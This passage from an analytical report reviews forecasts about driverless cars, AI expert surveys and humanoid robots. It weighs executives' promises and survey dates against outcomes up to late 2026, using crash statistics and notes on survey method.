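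| 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Complete autonomy | about 2017 | Tesla owners still had to supervise their cars at the start of 2026 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by the deadline |
| 2016 | Ford | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service | 2021 | Ford shut its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
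| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM gave up on the service in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis, enough for a million trips a day | about 2022 | Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla started a service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and a safety monitor in each |

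A larger set of promises fared no better than these famous cases, which matters because people remember failures better than successes. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) tracks twenty promises that he collected from executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of the twenty as fulfilled. His standard is strict, since he does not consider a car driverless if remote staff help it.

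Whether Brin's promise came true depends on what counts as "experiencing" a self-driving car. In April 2017, within his five years, Waymo invited families in Phoenix to ride in its cars with an employee behind the wheel. His forecast was right if those rides count, but three years too early if the driver's seat has to be empty.

Waymo's more recent promises have been much more reliable. It said it would add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did. For 2026 it promised five more cities, for a total of ten, and by November it was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). When it made these promises, Waymo had already launched in several cities. Tesla was at an earlier stage, and its short-range promises were also poor. In October 2025 Musk said the Austin fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year. In November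 he said it would double, which by Brooks's calculation meant a fleet of about 60.

### Why a good demonstration says little about the date

A taxi service needs cars that almost never fail, and a short trip cannot show how rare failures are. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a paper that RAND published in 2016, calculated how much driving would be enough. Let *F* be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *F*, a company needs a clean run so long that cars failing at rate *F* would manage it only 5% of the time:

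(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *F*, this gives

*n* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile and *n* is about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously, less than half a percent of the distance.

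That figure assumes no deaths at all. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. It also establishes only that the cars are no worse than people. Suppose they are really 20% safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at 95% confidence, a company would have to drive

*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))²

miles, where *H* is the human death rate per mile and λ is the cars' rate, 20% lower. The answer is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the imaginary fleet. The closer the cars are to human drivers, the longer it takes to tell them apart. Less serious events are easier to measure because they are common. A clean run of 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries, which then occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

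Used in reverse, the formula also shows how little a demonstration proves. Finishing DARPA's 60-mile city course without a failure showed, at 95% confidence, only that a car failed no more than once every 20 miles on average. American drivers went about 1.3 million miles per reported injury. Getting from 20 miles to 1.3 million requires halving the failure rate sixteen times, which at one halving a year from 2007 would have taken until 2023. Nobody knows the actual pace, and a race failure is not equivalent to an injury, but the gap helps to explain how people who watched the 2007 race could be so wrong about when driverless cars would arrive.

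Each halving also tends to be harder than the last, because engineers fix the common problems first, which leaves a long list of rare situations. Google's early fleet drove 1.3 million miles, which gave it about a 12% chance of encountering at least once a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles. Waymo now drives around 4 million miles a week and would encounter the same situation a couple of times a month, so some faults become visible only after a service has grown.

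The last year has supplied several examples. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 because some had driven into closed ramps and construction zones. (A recall of this sort is usually a software update.)

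Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. They did not say that services would have to wait for such proof, and companies did not wait for it. Regulators allowed them to rely on simulation, records of minor crashes and small launches.

### The services in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week early in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. State data give a firmer figure for California alone, which Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* as 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, which matters for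 profit, although human taxi drivers also spend a lot of time driving empty.

Herger points out in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) that Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet. The June recall suggests that it had at least 3,900 cars. More than 1,000 of them are in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Even this growth was slower than a simple extrapolation suggested. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and said at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. Waymo reported about half that number.

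Waymo's biggest setback has been on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 because of construction zones, and resumed in July. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an imminent hazard. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets but still serves ordinary streets.

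Zoox, which Amazon owns, has a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. At the start of 2026 it was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and Brooks judged it about two years behind Waymo. He did not regard Tesla as a real competitor. Tesla's cars in Austin had an employee in the front passenger seat, and he thought the company was years from deploying the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla introduced the Cybercab in Austin later in 2026, so he was too pessimistic about at least the launch. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation a day later, the Los Angeles Times reports.

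China has services on a similar scale to Waymo's. Baidu, the search company, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides by its Apollo Go taxis in the third quarter of 2025, or nearly 240,000 a week. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in large Chinese cities and have expanded to the Gulf. The Chinese companies publish ride counts, but outside researchers have far less information about their crashes.

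### How often the cars crash

The most detailed crash record comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and the company estimates that human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any reported injury, the numbers are roughly 180 and 1,020.

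Waymo's researchers take the human crash rates from police records in the counties where the company operates and weight them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They count every crash regardless of fault. They also raise the human rate for the any-injury comparison, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. They published the method and the results for the first 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal.

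The comparison has limits. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it is an easier standard than a sober driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly tests how much this matters. It found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars and 92% fewer than all cars. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so its record cannot be used to assess the California regulator's complaint. Finally, Waymo pools miles driven by many versions of its software, while Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes a constant failure rate.

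Waymo also cannot yet make a separate claim about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles of driving. At least two people have died in crashes involving a Waymo. Other drivers' mistakes seem to have started both crashes, but two deaths is too close to three to show a lower death rate. With two deaths, the formula requires about 580 million miles to show that.

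The best independent study supports Waymo's main claim. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that a person would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable driver would have reported. Waymo's cars were in 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

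The result varied by city: 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would report. But other researchers, who had no reason to favour Waymo, used a different method and got a similar result for injuries.

No one can do the same for the other American companies, because they do not publish their mileage. Tesla reported at least seven crashes in Austin by October 2025, a count that means little without the mileage. Waymo does most of the driverless driving in California, so its large share of the crashes there does not by itself show that its cars are less safe. They were in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes that the state recorded in 2026 up to 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

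### From a private car to a taxi with remote help

In the 2010s, "self-driving car" generally meant a car that a family could buy and send anywhere, with no human driving it from inside or remotely. The term now usually means a taxi that a company runs in an area it has mapped.

The change made the problem much easier. A private buyer expects the car to cope with snow, dirt tracks and a holiday in another state. A taxi company can choose its cities, refuse trips outside the boundary, suspend service in a storm and have mechanics check the sensors every night. It can also spread the cost of expensive equipment over many rides a day. Engineers distinguish these cases on a scale of automation. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without supervision under certain conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would do so everywhere. The IIHS notes that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist.

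Taxi companies can also keep people on call. When a Waymo encounters something it cannot interpret, it can request help from a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The car still steers and brakes itself. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 to do things like shut a door a passenger left open.

Remote help caused problems for Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that this was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark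 signals that day and the requests came in faster than staff could answer. Cars waiting in the road for replies added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

The underlying problem was that all the cars needed help at once. If a fleet of 1,000 cars sends one request per car per hour, and each takes a minute to answer, about 17 workers are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the company needs 200. These numbers are invented, since Waymo does not say how often its cars ask for help. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately is poorly suited to setting such priorities.

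Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks in its early days and would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. Brooks read this as Waymo removing a safety check because it didn't have enough people to run it.

Whether these cars count as driverless depends partly on the definition. Brooks says that Level 4 promises no human help, so current services fall short of it. Waymo replies that its workers only supply information, and that an outside audit found its cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards. Passengers and pedestrians have most reason to care that nobody in the car can take over, while investors may care more about the number of workers per car, because the point was to eliminate the driver's wages. A forecast of "driverless taxis by 2020" came true in Phoenix by Waymo's definition but not by Brooks's, and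 probably nobody who made such a forecast in 2015 specified which definition they meant.

### How wrong the forecasters were

Forecasters who promised a private car that drives itself anywhere can fairly be said to have been wrong by a decade. Musk promised one for about 2017, but at the start of 2026 his customers still had to watch the road. Forecasts of fleet size were even less accurate. Musk predicted a million robotaxis for 2020, and six years later the largest American fleet had a few thousand.

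Alternatively, they may have been right about the technology and wrong only about its spread. This reading fits the more modest promises. Google and General Motors each missed by about three years, if the test is a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and the resulting cars seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do. A technology can also work and still have a small share of the market. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts driverless cars at 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster it interviewed, expected 2.2% in 2027, which is the 2024 share doubled every year, while the median expert on the institute's panel said 7.3%. He thought the experts had paid too little attention to factories and to city-by-city regulation.

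Waymo expanded slowly partly because it had to find out whether its cars could cope with each new place, so the second reading is too generous if it treats the spread of driverless cars as separate from the technology. Waymo's cars stopped using freeways in November because they had driven into construction zones, even after a recall meant to prevent it. This failure of capability reduced the area where the service was useful.

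Some companies never delivered what they had announced. Uber sold its driverless-car unit in 2020, Ford closed Argo two years later, and Cruise gave up its San Francisco service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Someone who predicted in 2017 that a driverless taxi service would exist by 2021 would have been right because of Waymo, but someone who believed a particular company's date would probably have been wrong.

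Companies are still announcing new dates. In late 2026 Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, said it would add another 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. To reach 30,000 from a few hundred, it would have to more than triple its fleet every year for four years. Waymo's rides grew about that fast, but only for two years, between 2024 and early 2026.

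## Surveys and forecasting panels on what robots will do

The car makers had something to sell when they announced their dates. Researchers have tried to get more disinterested forecasts by asking many people who work on AI and combining their answers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. The Forecasting Research Institute instead runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who get new questions every month. Some of the dates in the first AI Impacts survey have already passed.

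### How the 2016 survey worked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 invited, 352 (21%) responded. They were experts in machine learning, not robotics in particular, but this may not matter much. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked both roboticists and AI experts almost the same question about human-level machines, and the median answer was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts.

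The researchers asked when 32 tasks would become feasible, when machines could take over certain jobs, and when machines would be better than people at everything. To keep the survey short, they gave each person only some of the questions, so the date for folding laundry comes from 30 people's answers and the date for a running race from 28.

They asked for every date in one of two ways. Some people gave the years by which they thought the chance of the event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve of probability over time.

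The researchers then drew a smooth curve through or near each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, which between them set how soon the curve rises and how steeply. For each person, they picked the two numbers that made the squared gaps between the curve and the three points as small as possible. Finally, they averaged the curves. If *Fᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives for year *t*, the combined forecast from *N* people is

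*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*

where the last term belongs to the *N*th person. The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

An average of probabilities can differ a lot from the typical opinion. Suppose three people give a 5%, 10% and 90% chance that robots will iron shirts by 2035. The average is 35%, although two of the three put the chance at 10% or less.

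### What happened to the physical tasks

The table has the survey's three robot tasks, one job and, for comparison, a mathematics contest. The dates count from the middle of 2016.

| Task | Even chance by | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | start of 2022 | Not shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set | late 2024 | Not shown |
| Drive a truck for a living | 2027 | Driverless on a few American routes |
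| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2028 | Robots seem fast enough since April 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |

For laundry, the robot has to work "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Robots could fold clothes by 2022, but slowly. A Japanese machine called Laundroid took several minutes to fold each garment, and its maker went bankrupt in 2019. In 2025 Dyna Robotics, a Californian startup, reported that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours with very few failures, at about 60% of human speed. Napkins are much easier to fold than a pile of shirts, jumpers and trousers. No company appears to have matched shop staff at folding mixed clothes, so the predicted date was too early by more than four years.

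AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so one possible defence of the respondents is that a laundry robot has been feasible since 2022 but no one has chosen to build one. This is hard to believe, because several well-funded companies have been trying to build one for years.

The LEGO task requires a robot to assemble any set from the pieces and the instructions, using hardware not designed for the purpose. The largest sets have more than 10,000 pieces. In 2025 the American company Generalist AI showed a pair of robot arms copying small structures that a person had just built from a few bricks. This was impressive but far short of the task, so this date was also too early.

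Truck driving was one of the jobs, so for the forecast to come true, machines must do it better and more cheaply than people. Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but the company still loses money, and truckers also secure loads, back up to crowded loading docks and drive through snow. The forecast has about a year left and will probably turn out too early, unless one counts only motorway driving.

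The running race went the other way. In April 2025 the organisers of a half-marathon in Beijing let humanoid robots compete on a separate track. The fastest, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, against just over an hour for the human winner. It fell once, needed new batteries along the way and followed a person who ran ahead of it. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor steered itself over the same distance in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, well under the human world record of about 57 minutes. (Another Honor robot finished in about 48 minutes, but a person was controlling it remotely.)

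At the winner's average speed, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds. The forecast has not strictly come true, because nobody has raced a robot against the fastest people over 5 km through city streets, and a separate track spares the robot from dodging other runners. But robots seem to have managed the hard part, running fast enough, about two years before the predicted date.

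The researchers' forecast for mathematics was much less accurate. They gave an even chance of AI matching the best students in the Putnam contest by 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human had scored 90. The exam was already public by then, which makes the result slightly weaker evidence, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late.

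So the same people, answering at the same time, expected laundry too early and mathematics far too late. This fits Moravec's paradox fairly well. The running result fits less well, because balance and movement are supposed to be among the skills that evolution made easy for people but that are hard for machines. Running may be easier for robots than folding a shirt because a runner touches little except the ground, whereas cloth changes shape whenever the robot moves it.

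### How the dates have moved since 2016

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers drawn from six conferences and journals. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 1,580 researchers remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

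| Survey | Machines better at all tasks (50%) | All occupations automatable (50%) | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The date for all tasks barely moved in the first six years, then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. But for the 32 particular tasks that appeared in both surveys, the date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The chatbots seem to have changed the researchers' general sense of how fast AI was going more than their view of any specific problem.

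The forecasts for folding laundry show how slowly researchers can adjust these dates. After the 2016 forecast had failed, researchers in 2023 still thought a laundry-folding robot was likely within ten years. They also considered a new physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, given the same information an electrician would get. They gave this an even chance within 17 years, or by 2040.

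The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. People at these companies tend to expect faster progress, so a sample with more of them would probably give earlier dates.

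### Two questions that should have the same answer

The gap in the last column of the table is the strangest result in the four surveys. The researchers used "high-level machine intelligence" to mean that machines working without help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" to mean that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. In both cases they told respondents to think about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

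In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart. The dates should be close together, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and it is hard to think of one that machines couldn't do if they could do every task. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But AI Impacts assigned people to the questions at random, so the gap must come from the questions and not from who answered them.

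The 2016 survey has an even plainer example of inconsistent forecasts. Researchers gave an even chance of machines being better at every task within 45 years. But when asked about the job of AI researcher, those who had studied in Europe said 80 years, those from Asia 109 and those from North America 124. AI research consists of tasks, so machines should be better at it no later than they are better at every task.

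Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Before answering the question about all occupations, people considered four specific jobs and then named one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of difficulties. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. Some may also have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

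One of their suggestions, which matters particularly for robots, is that people may imagine physical work when they hear "occupation" and mostly mental work when they hear "task". If so, 2042 is a forecast about software, and 2098 is closer to a forecast about software and robots together. The later date would then be more relevant to when machines will replace plumbers.

The answers about which jobs will last longest give this explanation little support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. Many AI researchers thus thought that jobs like their own would be among the last to be automated. If they had been thinking of physical work, they would presumably have named construction and repair more often, but these were not in the top five.

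### Naming a year or naming a probability

Forecasts also depended on how the question asked for a date. In 2023, AI Impacts again assigned people at random, this time to one of two logically equivalent questions. People asked to name the year for each probability gave an even chance of machines being better than humans at all tasks within 17 years, while those asked to name the probability for each year gave an even chance within 34 years.

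The raw answers, listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), show the effect before anyone fits a curve. The typical person asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years. The typical person asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%, and the figure reached 50% only for 40 years. Other researchers had seen the same pattern before the AI Impacts surveys. No one has shown which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, and AI Impacts averages the two.

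The forecast also depends on how people's answers are combined. Adamczewski took the median of the probabilities for each year instead of the average, and he merged the questions about tasks and occupations into one. From the same data, he got a 50% chance of full automation by 2073, while the published figures were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. He was not confident that the median was the better choice, but he was much more confident that a summary should show how widely people disagree. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

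He also found that the gamma curve often fits badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Still, replacing the gamma with a curve that went through all three points barely changed the combined dates.

### What gaps of decades imply

Surveying more people normally shrinks the margin of error, but not these gaps, which come from the wording of the questions. With 1,714 answers, AI Impacts could measure the average reply to its question about tasks quite precisely. Another 10,000 answers would have made that average more precise but would not have narrowed the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations.

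The usual argument for combining many guesses is that individual errors cancel out. This works if some people guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. If a question's wording pushes nearly everyone in the same direction, the average moves too. Here, forecasts shift by at least 17 years depending on whether the question asks for a year or a probability, and by more than 50 years depending on whether it asks about tasks or occupations.

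Most respondents probably had no date in mind before they opened the survey. They probably made one up on the spot, and the details of the question influenced their answers. A headline such as "AI experts expect human-level machines by 2042" suggests a settled opinion that may not exist. Adamczewski also found that journalists reported the date for tasks far more often than the later date for occupations.

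Grace and colleagues admit that their respondents have no special skill in forecasting and that framing effects count against the accuracy of the answers. They still think the surveys are worth running, because AI researchers know the technology and decision-makers have to rely on educated guesses. This is reasonable, but comparisons between surveys are more informative than any single date, because the wording stays the same. The move from 2061 to 2042 is good evidence that researchers now expect AI to advance faster, even if neither year is a reliable forecast.

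### The standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants give written reasons for their forecasts.

Many of the questions have short deadlines and precise tests, an advantage over the AI Impacts surveys. A group of questions in 2026 covered robots, including when one would make coffee in kitchens it had never seen and when one would remove a patient's appendix without assistance. Success at either task is far easier to judge than success at "every task", the wording in the AI Impacts surveys. The coffee question resembles a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed years ago, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and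 works out how to make a cup of coffee.

Forecasts about robots making coffee can be checked sooner than forecasts about robots performing surgery. A company can try its robot in a hundred kitchens in a few weeks, and a failure does little harm. No hospital will let a robot operate alone just to find out whether it can. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a robot carry out part of a gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs, with no surgeon guiding the instruments. Moving from there to a living patient requires years of trials and a regulator's consent, so the date of the first unassisted appendectomy will depend partly on these requirements, even if a robot could do it earlier.

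Experts on the panel disagree widely, and each is also unsure of their own forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the total spread of the forecasts, so about half the uncertainty would remain even if the experts all agreed. Members of the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions, according to Portfolio.

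The panel has also given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals, but only in occupations that are mainly non-physical. A machine with no body could meet it, so these dates are not direct forecasts about robots.

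These dates are later than the AI Impacts date of 2042 for every task, even though "every task" includes the physical ones. Machines can't master all work eight years before they master office work. But different people made the two forecasts in different years, and the panel is forecasting its own agreement as well as the technology, so the mismatch doesn't mean any forecaster is inconsistent. It is another reason not to treat either date as what "the experts" believe.

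### The dispute over the scenario question

Answers to precise questions can still be misinterpreted. In an early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. It asked panel members what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the closest to reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute first presented these figures as the chances the experts gave each scenario, rather than as predicted shares of the panel.

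The share of experts expected to choose a scenario can differ from the probability that the panel will choose it. Suppose one expert is certain that progress by 2030 will fall somewhere between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of her colleagues will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that the panel will pick the rapid scenario, while the second thinks there is a 23% chance.

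The blogger titotal explained the error in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute then corrected its report and announcement, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The figures can still be used as forecasts of how the panel will vote, but converting them into the probability of each scenario would require knowing how divided each expert expected the vote to be.

Critics also objected to the scenarios themselves. One argued that even the slow scenario described something close to human-level AI, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. The robots in that scenario were much less advanced than its software. They did repetitive precision work in advanced factories, such as handling silicon wafers, as factory machines have done for decades. Someone who expected modest software and excellent robots, or the reverse, would have had trouble choosing any of the three scenarios.

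Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts and build up a record, similarly combines software and robots. People often quote its forecast for the first general AI system as a date for AGI. The question resolves only when a single system has passed a long conversational test, answered expert questions in many subjects, solved programming problems and directed a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Few people who quote the date seem to realise that, if robots are the slowest part, it is mostly a forecast of when a robot will be able to assemble the car.

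### How accurate forecasters have been on AI

None of these panels has a long record yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute has scored some forecasts from an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran in 2022 with 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Most of the questions concerned catastrophes later in the century, but some had near deadlines, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of them.

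Both groups underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions covered tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. For that question, the Brier scores are about 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

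Across all 38 questions, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. This is some evidence that good general forecasters can make up for not being specialists. It is also mildly reassuring about the experts, because experts in earlier studies of political forecasting often did worse than simple statistical rules.

The experts did noticeably better on the four AI questions, though still badly, so the overall result does not show that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI. The 38 questions also provide less evidence than 38 independent questions would. All four AI results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so a person who underestimated it would have been wrong on all four. With so few independent questions, the comparison could easily miss a real but moderate difference between the groups.

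The scores also can't settle the large disagreement between superforecasters and experts about long-run risk. The institute found that participants who scored well on the short-term questions were about as worried about human extinction as those who scored badly.

The four questions involved only text and mathematics, so the forecasters' underestimates of AI don't show that robots will come sooner than the panels expect. The researchers of 2016 also underestimated progress in mathematics, by a quarter of a century in the case of the Putnam contest, but were too optimistic about robots doing laundry.

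## Delivery dates for humanoid robots: Tesla Optimus and its rivals

Companies that make humanoid robots announce dates for particular products, usually a year or two ahead, so their forecasts are easier to check than the survey answers. Tesla has one of the longest public records of such forecasts. It announced its humanoid, Optimus, in August 2021 with a dancer on stage in a robot costume, and Elon Musk has kept giving dates for it since.

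### The Optimus dates

Musk made most of these promises at public events or on quarterly earnings calls. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* recounts several of them.

| Date of statement | Promise | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | A prototype walked on stage in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production, hopefully, in 2023 | Tesla had only prototypes in 2023 |
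| September 2022 | Customers can order one in three to five years | Not settled, since the five years end in September 2027 |
| April 2024 | Useful factory work by the end of 2024, and perhaps outside sales by the end of 2025 | No outside sales in 2025, and the robots were still mainly learning in January 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Several hundred in use by January 2026 |
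| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Musk moved them to about the end of 2027 |
| April 2026 | Production at Fremont, California, from late July or August | Tesla announced in October that it had started |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | A very useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

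The only promise Tesla clearly met on time was the first, which required just one working machine. When Musk gave the figure of 10,000 robots, he said Tesla would probably miss it but would make several thousand. A year later, he told investors that several hundred robots were deployed, mainly for learning rather than productive work, and that the project was still at the research stage. Tesla may have built more robots than it deployed, but even his forecast of several thousand seems to have been much too high.

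Nobody outside Tesla can tell how many Optimus robots it has made at Fremont. IBTimes Australia cited supply-chain reports from early September 2026 that Tesla was aiming for 1,000 robots a week by the end of that month. On 21 October Tesla told shareholders that it had begun making its first production-quality robots. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla gave neither a price nor the number of robots it had made.

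On the same day, Musk moved customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports three reasons for the delay: the robot's hands, durability and AI. Musk wanted to be sure a robot would not wear out after a month of use. He also claimed that no rival was close to Tesla, but Lambert thinks the Chinese car maker XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along.

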